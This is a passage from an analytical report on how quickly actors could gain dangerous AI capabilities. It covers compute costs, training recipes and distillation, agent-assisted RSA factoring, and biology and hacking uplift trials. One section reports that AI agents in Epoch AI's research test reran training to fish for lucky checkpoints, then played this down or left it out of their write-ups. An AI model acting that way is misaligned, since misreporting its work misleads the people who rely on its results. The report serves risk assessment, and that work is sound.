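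- Moonshot says that K3, which came out about a year after Kimi K2, turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently. Chips for machine learning had been doubling in value for money about every two years when Pilz and colleagues wrote. Together these make about 3.5-fold a year.

At these rates, a thousandfold gap would take five to six years to close. The rates are less certain than their close agreement suggests, because they come from three very different kinds of model and the only recent figure is a developer's claim about its own product. But the training estimates are all well below 13, so a group that can download a model will usually wait much less time than one that has to train its own.

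A potential misuser might have to wait longer than 2.7 years, because the cheapest model that reaches a given score is sometimes closed, and its developer can refuse harmful requests. The misuser might then have to wait for an equally cheap open-weight model. The wait could also be shorter, because the formula assumes a fixed budget. If the budget doubled each year, costs would fall 26-fold a year relative to the budget, and the wait would shrink to 2.1 years.

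### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

A state with a tenth of the fissile material needed for a bomb can't build one, but an actor with a tenth of the chips can often do the same computation in ten times as long, provided the model fits in memory. With far fewer chips, the delay becomes impractical. On eight chips instead of 512, the 70-day training run for A.X K2 would take more than 12 years, so it would be quicker to wait for costs to fall.

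The largest projects provide the best case for treating computing power as AI's fissile material. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. They calculated how much heat the visible cooling equipment could remove, and from that inferred how much power the buildings could use and how many chips Huawei had probably installed. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times the capacity of the Inner Mongolia site.

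A country can't close a gap like that quickly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Chinese site has cost $6.4 billion so far. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building began operating in June 2025. Epoch AI expects the site to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, about an eighth of Colossus 2's present capacity.

Export controls limit how much computing power Huawei can produce, so money is not the only constraint. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. The scarcest input is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's usable supply is 73 times Huawei's in 2026, a gap it expects to narrow to 11 times by 2028. By then, Huawei's main problem will increasingly be the performance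 of each chip. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

One site is weak evidence about a whole country, though. Cottier and Bye think that two of the other Chinese sites they examined probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a report that Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, has built a much larger site with only Chinese chips and switched on part of it. Data centres are also sometimes used by companies that don't own them. SpaceX's earlier Colossus 1 now serves Anthropic, according to Epoch AI.

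Horinger's size also looks like much less of a limit on whether China can train a capable model at all. The A.X K2 plan called for the equivalent of about 1,280 H100s for 70 days. In theory, Horinger could do that much computation in little more than a day, although it would be hard to use every chip efficiently on one model. The gap with Colossus 2 therefore affects who can lead and how many people each side can serve, but it doesn't stop China from producing models that others can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese despite the shortage of chips.

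At $46 each, a thousand long hacking runs a day would cost about $17 million a year, which a state could afford but most criminal groups could not. Limiting computing power might therefore reduce the number of attacks, even if it couldn't prevent any particular one.

But many misusers need only a few successes, and they can rent the computing power they need. A single run costs less than $100, and 16 chips are enough for one of the largest open-weight models. Some potentially dangerous models take little computing power even to train from scratch. Pilz and colleagues note that training the first AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations. That is about half as many as the fine-tuning job for K3. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

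Computing power is a plausible bottleneck for a government that wants to build a leading model or run one for a whole country, and for a group that wants to attack thousands of targets at once. It is probably not the bottleneck for a small group with one target and an adequate open-weight model. Unlike uranium, chips can be rented by the hour, so the small group needs only enough money and a company willing to rent to it. It may spend far longer learning to use the chips than getting access to them.

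## Training recipes and the skill to use them

An actor with a model's weights and enough chips can run the model as it is, but also needs know-how to change it substantially or make another like it. Developers have published some of this knowledge as training recipes. The rest is tacit knowledge held by people who have trained models before.

### What DeepSeek published about R1

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and a paper on how it was made. DeepSeek started from a large model it had already trained. It gave the model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and rewarded correct answers through reinforcement learning. The resulting model reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. For the final version, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model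 on a few thousand readable worked examples and then repeated the reinforcement learning. It used the result to generate about 600,000 more examples, added 200,000 on other subjects, fine-tuned on all of them, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's paper gives the order of the training steps, the reward rules and two methods that failed, but the company did not release the training data or code. Within days of the paper's release, engineers at Hugging Face started a public project to rebuild the missing parts.

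Such omissions can leave other teams with weaker results. DeepSeek had also applied its reinforcement learning directly to a smaller open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which then scored 47 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition. Yu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried the same basic method on the same model and got only 30 percent. They explain in *DAPO* (2025) that the model's answers had become too similar too early, so it stopped finding better ones, and that the reward signal was noisy. After fixing these and other problems, they reached 50 percent in half as many training steps as DeepSeek.

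*DAPO* came out about eight weeks after DeepSeek's paper, so a strong team needed around two months to fill the gaps, or somewhat longer if it had started on the problem earlier. A weaker team might have stopped at 30 percent and attributed that score to the model's limits. Yu and colleagues published their code and data, so the next team did not have to repeat the work.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, publishes much more. With Olmo 3, in November 2025, it released the training data, the code for each stage, and versions of the model saved during training. Anyone with enough chips can restart the training partway through, change one thing and see the effect. Ai2 also publishes details that engineers usually learn on the job. *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, its report on the previous generation, traces sudden jumps in training error to documents full of repeated text, and gives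 the rule Ai2 used to remove those documents.

Even a complete recipe records what worked for one model on one set of machines. When Meta trained its OPT-175B model, hardware failures forced engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months, according to the company's 2022 paper. When training became unstable, they went back to an earlier saved version and continued with smaller changes to the weights. A new team can read that this worked, but it still has to notice the instability in time and decide how far back to go.

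### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer acquire a capability without the recipe.

DeepSeek compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-32B. Reinforcement learning brought the model to 47 percent on the mathematics competition, while fine-tuning the same model on the 800,000 examples prepared for R1 brought it to 72.6 percent. For a model of this size, training on the stronger model's answers worked better than applying the stronger model's own training method. This is probably because reinforcement learning can reward good reasoning only after the model has produced it by chance, whereas distillation provides examples of good reasoning from the start.

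It can also be very cheap. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1* (2025), fine-tuned a version of the same Qwen model on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers taken from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, about seven chip-hours, or roughly $20 at the rental price assumed earlier. The model went from solving 8 of the competition's 30 problems to solving 15. A thousand examples can hardly have taught it that much mathematics, so they probably brought out an ability it already had from its original training.

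A student model trained by distillation learns only what appears in the stronger model's answers, which may be why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other things. Its developer also learns little about how to go beyond the stronger model. DeepSeek's paper concludes that further advances may still need more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. A group that relies on distillation can therefore stay close behind the leaders for as long as it can get their models' outputs, but it still depends on them.

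Blocking distillation would slow such a group down without stopping it. Commey treats it as one of several independent routes to an adequate substitute, and the yearly rates of the separate routes add up:

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …

The average wait is 1 ÷ λ, where λ is the yearly rate. Commey's starting rate for sophisticated attackers, 0.95 a year, gives an average wait of 1.05 years. If distillation accounted for 0.25 of that 0.95 (an invented figure), blocking it completely would leave a rate of 0.70 and an average wait of 1.43 years, which is four and a half months longer.

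### What a bomb design was worth

Nuclear history offers a longer record of people trying to follow someone else's recipe. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers from the American weapons laboratories for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They concluded that designers rely heavily on judgement, learned by working with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with test results. If design work stopped and nobody trained successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented", because a later government could read the documents but would have to rediscover part of the skill.

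The early programmes give this argument some support. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed account of the American plutonium bomb, yet the first Soviet test came four years after the country began its all-out effort in 1945. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and it took almost six years after deciding to build a bomb in 1947. The Americans had needed about three. However, both countries also had to build reactors and extract plutonium, which would have taken years however much their designers knew. The delays therefore show that a design was not enough, but not that tacit knowledge was the missing part.

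In an experiment in the 1960s, by contrast, the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information. After about two and a half years of part-time work, they produced a design the laboratory considered credible. So able newcomers could complete the design stage without a teacher, at least on paper. Nobody built the weapon, so the experiment gives no evidence about the skills needed to manufacture one.

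In the 1970s, A. Q. Khan, who had worked for a Dutch firm involved in Urenco's centrifuge programme, took centrifuge designs and knowledge of the parts suppliers home to Pakistan. Sweeney's simulation in *Nuclear Weapons Latency* suggested that Khan saved Pakistan little time, but found that he changed the country's route to a bomb.

The two findings are compatible, because a state with several routes finishes when the quickest one does:

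time to capability = the shortest of the times for the available routes

Suppose a state could get a bomb in 12 years with plutonium, or in 20 years with centrifuges it designed itself. If stolen designs cut the centrifuge route to 11 years, they save nine years on that route, but the state gets its bomb only one year sooner.

The weakness of the claim that Khan saved Pakistan little time is that it assumes how quickly Pakistan would have built a bomb without him, which no historical record can settle. Pakistan had also been pursuing plutonium, and France was going to supply a reprocessing plant but withdrew from the deal in 1978. If the plutonium route would have stalled for a decade, Khan saved a great deal of time.

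The same calculation applies to a stolen or leaked AI recipe. If a criminal group could never train a leading model but could download an equally capable one in six months, knowing how the leader trained its model gains the group six months at most. The recipe is worth more to a well-funded company close behind the leader, because that company has the chips to use it and may not soon be able to download a model that would make the recipe unnecessary.

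### Skill that carries over to the next model

Singapore's SEA-LION programme shows how a team can gain skills from practice that a training recipe alone doesn't provide. AI Singapore, the state-backed body that runs the programme, trained its first models for Southeast Asian languages from scratch in 2023. It built later versions on open-weight models, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Ward-Jackson and McBride credit the programme with skill in fine-tuning and continued pretraining (further training on a large body of new text).

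When AI Singapore moves from one base model to another, it keeps its regional texts, its tests and the staff who have done the job before. A ministry starting today could download the same base model just as quickly, but it would have none of these.

The SEA-LION team therefore presumably needs little time to use a new base model effectively for language work. The programme is weaker evidence about other tasks, because a team that is good at adapting a model to Thai or Malay may not know how to make it better at biology or hacking.

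### Giving AI agents the recipe

Epoch AI has tested how well AI agents manage without a recipe and what they do with one. The agents were AI models that could write code and run experiments on their own. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), two models tried to invent a training method as good as SDPO, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (GPUs are the type of chip most used for AI), a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

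GPT-5.6 Sol at first appeared to achieve 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. At similar running times, the figure fell to 15 percent, and even this smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Epoch AI then tested two newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, with a method derived from a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Both did better than the earlier models, but neither fully solved the task. Since newer models are usually more capable overall, knowing the recipe may explain only part of the improvement.

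A cleaner comparison uses the same model with and without the recipe. When the researchers gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, it still could not match the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. This evidence comes from a single training method, and another might be easier to copy, but it fits the experience of the human team that initially got 30 percent when following DeepSeek's published method.

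The agents also misreported their work. When they could not make progress, both original models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. The researchers caught this because they knew what to look for. A group that uses agents because it has no experienced researcher could easily believe the write-up and think it has a capability it lacks.

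### How far agents replace experienced people

Leading developers already delegate much of their research to agents. AISI's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, reports that agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

Agents seem to do better when the method is already known. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that reached 15 percent in Epoch AI's test, carried out the later stages of training for Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, on its own, given a fairly vague instruction. Sol presumably had OpenAI's code, data and machines, so it was closer to following an existing method than inventing one. Fine-tuning an open-weight model also takes routine work rather than invention, so this result is more worrying than the Epoch AI one when outsiders can get the weights.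 Still, OpenAI did not consider Sol able to run AI research in general, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three models in the family below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests a larger effect. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a November report by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It concluded that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

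This can be true even if agents working alone do badly on Epoch AI's test. Anthropic's researchers can give an agent a well-chosen task, recognise a bad result and try again. A tool that doubles their speed may help people without those skills much less, so the METR figure is a poor guide to how much time agents would save a newcomer. But if developers learn to automate this judgement too, and the resulting models spread, newcomers would gain the most because they lack that judgement themselves.

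### Two factoring records in sixteen days

In September 2026, two engineers used AI agents to carry out a factoring computation that had been possible for years. Factoring here means finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given large number, and RSA encryption depends on this being difficult. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge, and the size of the largest one factored has been a public record ever since.

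| Number | Size | Date of record | Computing used | Duration of the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years on ordinary processors | A few months |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | September 3, 2026 | About 4,900 GPU-days | About two weeks |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | September 19, 2026 | About 30 GPU-years | Ten days |

The team that factored RSA-250 in 2020 used a known algorithm, the number field sieve, and an open-source program, CADO-NFS, on tens of thousands of machines, according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition used the same algorithm and program for RSA-260. According to kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak summary of Lu's own account, Cognition's Devin agents helped rewrite the demanding parts for GPUs, tune the settings and organise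 the computation. Lu estimated the equivalent cost at $414,000, and the cost of sieving, the longest stage, at about a tenth of what the best publicly known methods had needed.

Stephen Weis of Anthropic did much the same for RSA-896. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that he used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) adds that the GPUs were otherwise idle.

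Neither record needed new mathematics. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the 2020 team, told Scientific American (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*) that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computing as RSA-250 and was "certainly feasible". RSA-250 took 2,700 core-years, so RSA-260 would take roughly 8,100. At an assumed two cents per core-hour, that would cost about $1.4 million. Many governments and companies could have paid that in any year since 2020. They had a latent capability but no strong reason to use it, since RSA-260 protects nothing. Agents and faster chips then made the job cheap enough for an engineer to try.

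The time the agents saved is harder to estimate. The two weeks for RSA-260 cover only the main computation and exclude preparing the software, much as breakout time excludes building the bomb. Lu also had relevant experience, having found a factor of an enormous number of another kind in 2019. Nobody ran the same project without agents for comparison. Scientific American's first report, written before Lu had explained his method, said that he had seemingly used no AI.

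Weis probably set the second record with little help from Lu's recipe for the first. Lu published his technical description on September 9, and Weis announced his result ten days later, after a ten-day computation, so he must have had most of his software ready when Lu's description appeared. Two people with good agents, the same open-source program and plenty of GPUs apparently reached the same capability separately within weeks of each other.

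Factoring suits agents unusually well because anyone can check the answer with a single division. An agent can also practise on smaller numbers and see at once whether a change made the program faster. In Epoch AI's test, by contrast, a useless method could look successful through luck. Agents are therefore likely to shorten the time to capability most for tasks with quick, reliable checks, such as making a known program run faster. They help less where a mistake shows up only after weeks of training.

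Weis also needed a lot of hardware. Using thirty GPU-years in ten days took about 1,100 GPUs on average, and *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that follows these records, puts the peak at 2,048. An AI company can use its own idle GPUs for very little money, but an outsider would have paid more than $900,000 at the price per GPU-day implied by Lu's estimate. The agents made up for missing programming time, but a group that couldn't pay for GPUs would still have needed to get access to them.

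The 2,048-bit keys in common use are still far too hard to factor, at an estimated 35 billion times the work of RSA-896. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring an older 1,024-bit key would take only about 30 times the work of RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years. That would take 2,048 GPUs a little over five months and cost about $28 million at Lu's prices. The estimate leaves out practical obstacles such as memory, which could raise these figures considerably. Nobody had publicly factored a number of that size by the start of December 2026, but several AI companies already own the chips to do it.

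## How studies estimate AI's help to misusers

AI agents can already supply some of the skill needed to adapt a model. Researchers want to know whether AI can do the same for a person trying to make a weapon or break into a network, but they can't ask volunteers to try either. Instead, they use substitutes that range from exams for the model to long experiments with people. Researchers learn much more from the experiments about what a person could do with AI, but the experiments are slow and expensive.

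### Testing the model alone

The cheapest method is to give the model a test. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.574 on the same test, compared with 0.221 for the experts. That figure comes from *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the model's system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a new model.

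Exams like these are becoming less useful. Epoch AI found that models mostly scored below human experts on biology risk tests in early 2023 and have since approached perfect scores on most of the public multiple-choice ones. A model that fails such a test probably can't help a misuser much, but evaluators learn little from a pass once every new model passes.

Newer tests examine judgement instead of recall. For *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from laboratory records and asked AI agents which experiment to run next. The best two agents met about 41 percent of the grading criteria, although one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks built on raw results from routine work with biological samples. Older tests use charts and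 images that scientists selected for publication, which are much tidier than the results people see in the lab.

A developer can also ask specialists to question a model and judge its answers. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small public example in which the molecular biologist Joshua Quick graded several models' answers to one ordinary question about a laboratory method. He gave 85 percent to two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 75 percent to the closed Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. One question graded by one person is too little evidence to rank the models, but a misuser refused by a closed model may lose little by switching to an open one.

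Expert questioning is biased because experts know what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong, while a beginner may do neither. It therefore measures the help available to someone who may need it least.

For hacking, researchers can run an AI agent on a practice network and see how far it gets, as AISI did with "The Last Ones". This is stronger evidence than a good exam score because it tests whether the agent can carry out a whole attack. If the agent can finish alone, its user needs little skill, but even if it gets stuck, a person who could help it past one hard step might still succeed.

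Biology has no real equivalent, because somebody still has to do the physical work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an attempt to get closer, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out as much of a project on harmless organisms as it could in a simulated laboratory. A simulation can leave out a lot of what goes wrong in a real laboratory.

### Comparing people with and without AI

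None of these methods includes the person whom the AI would be helping. In a randomised trial, researchers divide participants by lot, give one group access to AI and set both groups the same task. Because chance decides who gets AI, the groups should otherwise be much alike, and any gap between their results comes from the AI or from luck. If p₁ is the share of people who succeed with AI and p₀ is the share who succeed without it, uplift can be either of two numbers:

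uplift as a difference = p₁ − p₀

uplift as a ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

Some trials assess only a written plan. Anthropic has given people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the groups had 8 to 10 participants, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. In groups that small, one unusually able person can change the average a lot. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it examined in July 2025.

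Computer-based trials can produce large effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Zhang and colleagues, compared novices with AI to novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked on written questions over two months, and 47 with a scientific background did programming tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, according to *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026).

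*Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, says that even with AI the novices were right only about 17 percent of the time, and that none of them had to do any laboratory work.

### The Active Site trial

The best public evidence about hands-on work comes from Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports how 153 people with very little laboratory experience performed over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates from the Boston area, and about half studied a biological subject. None had more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the main techniques.

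The study randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Both groups could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube. The AI group could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, and staff gave them goals but no instructions. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

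Together, the tasks simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, as did five of the 76 without it.

| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
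| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | +4.2 points | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | +13.6 points | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | −2.8 points | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | +6.3 points | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | +3.8 points | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **−1.4 points** | **0.79 (0.24 to 2.62)** |

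The interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Every interval in the table includes 1, the value for no effect, so none of these results is statistically significant.

Whether AI helped more with growing cells or measuring RNA depends on whether we count added successes or compare success rates as a ratio. If 1,000 people attempted each task, these results imply that AI would add about 136 successes at growing cells but only 38 at measuring RNA. The ratio is higher for RNA because so few people could do that task without AI.

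The choice between the ratio and the difference matters most when someone applies a trial's result to a different task. Suppose an unaided attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing a much harder project. Multiplying by the RNA ratio raises that to about 1.6 in 1,000. Adding the RNA difference of 3.8 points raises it to 39 in 1,000, about 25 times the first estimate. The trial can't show which of the two, if either, would hold for the new task. If nobody succeeds at a project unaided, the ratio can't be calculated.

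The main result leaves open whether AI helped, because the interval runs from a cut of three-quarters in the success rate to an increase of more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Outside forecasters were also much too optimistic about the novices, expecting 12 and 27 percent. Those figures come from a survey of 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology and 30 people with strong forecasting records, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

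Other parts of the data slightly favour AI. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent chance that the true effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had fixed in advance. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, more of the AI group than of the other group got that far. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. An estimate of time to capability could use a figure like that, although it covers only one task.

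### Wrong advice and untrained hands

o3 beat most virologists on paper, yet people who had it in the laboratory hardly did better than people with a search engine. The obvious explanation is tacit knowledge. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone else and then failing repeatedly under supervision. On this view AI has made instructions easier to find, and instructions were never the hard part. Participants in both groups of the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video shows what the hands should be doing.

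Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They write for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and estimate how long a beginner needs to acquire each kind:

- Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without.
- Running a whole procedure in the right order and on time takes weeks to months, as does learning to recognise common failures.
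- Adapting a procedure to a different laboratory takes months to years.
- Diagnosing a failure that no document describes takes years.

They accept that the need for expert judgement is a real barrier, but they object to assuming that every novice must have all of it, because a given harmful project may not require the hardest skills.

The Active Site results partly support both sides. More than half of the people without AI learned to keep cells growing, which many experts had thought depended on sterile technique and a practised eye. But fewer than one in fifteen finished all three core tasks, even though Active Site had supplied the laboratory and materials.

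In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on the DNA task, the one core task at which the AI group did slightly worse. The task begins with choosing materials and a method, which requires no laboratory work, so a language model should be good at that step.

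The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials, and 12 as having finished the task. A success rate of 12 in 56, or 21 percent, points to clumsy hands. But many of those 56 had asked for wrong materials as well as right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see what people had used in their last attempt, and got a different picture:

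| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Asked for any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60 people, 29 followed a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41 percent) succeeded. More people failed because of a bad plan (31) than failed despite a workable one (17). If all 60 had followed a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12.

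That is probably too high. As Rodriguez and colleagues point out, people with a wrong plan might have failed at the bench anyway. Those who found the right plan may also have been more careful. The internet group faced the same choice without AI and did about as well. The count therefore explains why AI added so little, rather than why the task was hard.

Still, in the transcripts, the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most serious mistakes, and that the older models did much worse on badly worded questions, which beginners are likely to ask. Better advice should help people who failed because they lacked it. Measuring how much it helps would take another trial, since the models' written answers have improved but the novices' hands-on skill has not.

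### Trials with newer models

Developers have tested people using later models, mostly on written work. In Anthropic's virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview, participants who used the model to write a laboratory protocol averaged 4.3 critical failures, according to *RSP Evaluations*. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In a separate trial built around a catastrophic scenario, the assessors found no plan that was both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed.

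In the developer's automated test, the same model had scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, above the benchmark of 0.80. These scores were considerably more worrying than the results of the trials with people.

The size of the improvement in the virology trial also depends on which model is used for comparison. Participants using Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 6.6 critical failures, so Mythos Preview looks like an improvement of about a third. Participants using the older Claude Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, and compared with that, the improvement is less than a quarter. Either Opus 4.6 was worse than Opus 4.5 at this task, or chance alone can shift the results of trials like this by about one failure.

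Anthropic's threshold for its most serious category of biological and chemical risk concerns strong actors rather than novices. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, describes the test as whether the model would let a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel weapon. Anthropic concluded that it would not. MCNAIR notes that this conclusion depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work, and knows of no new automated test for this threshold since May 2026. A developer that releases models every few months therefore has to choose between automated tests, which are easy to pass, and trials, which are slow.

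Governments have begun to commission trials for hacking as well. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial randomly assigned 157 people to tackle security challenges with or without AI, to learn about attackers below expert level. Such a trial avoids the biggest weakness of computer-based biology trials, because hackers also do their real work at a computer. The remaining difference from a real attack is that participants attack practice targets rather than defended ones.

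### Choosing the baseline

All these results depend on what the group without AI can use. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued that the risk of publishing a model's weights is only the risk it adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. They proposed that anyone claiming such a risk should name the threat, describe the risk and defences that exist without the open model, give evidence of the added risk, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state the remaining uncertainties. They found that research at the time was too weak by this standard to show how much risk open models added.

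It is reasonable to ask how much help a model adds to the resources people already have, because a model that explains something from a textbook gives little new help to a person who owns the textbook. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it compared Claude with the internet, the alternative people could most easily reach.

Problems arise when the baseline changes. Suppose 5 percent of people can complete some harmful task without AI, and each of five model releases with published weights adds three percentage points.

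| | Success rate | Gain over the previous model | Ratio to the previous model | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | | | |
| Release 1 | 8% | 3 points | 1.60 | 3 points |
| Release 2 | 11% | 3 points | 1.38 | 6 points |
| Release 3 | 14% | 3 points | 1.27 | 9 points |
| Release 4 | 17% | 3 points | 1.21 | 12 points |
| Release 5 | 20% | 3 points | 1.18 | 15 points |

If the rule is to allow any release that adds less than five points to what is available, all five pass, and the success rate quadruples. Measured as a ratio, each release even looks more harmless than the one before. With p₀ for the success rate without AI and pₙ for the rate after the nth release, the steps always add up to the whole:

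(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁) = pₙ − p₀

Critics of marginal uplift therefore worry that a series of acceptable steps can lead somewhere that nobody would have accepted at the start.

Its defenders reply that a release can add only help that was not already available. Once anyone can download the fourth model, blocking the fifth prevents three points of harm rather than fifteen. The developer of the fifth model can't undo the earlier releases, and withholding the model would also deny it to everyone with a good use for it. OpenAI relied on this reasoning when it compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss models with existing open models.

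The reply is right about a single release, but the critics object to the rule. Suppose two developers are about to publish equally capable models, either of which alone would add ten points. Each can truthfully say that its own release adds nothing, because the other model will be available anyway. Both publish, and the ten points are added even though the rule attributes them to neither release.

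Comparing a new model with the last release also assumes that a misuser can use the last release. A closed model that refuses the request, and whose provider closes the account, is much less useful to a misuser than a model running on their own machine. An open-weight model can therefore provide a large marginal uplift even if a closed model with the same ability came out months earlier.

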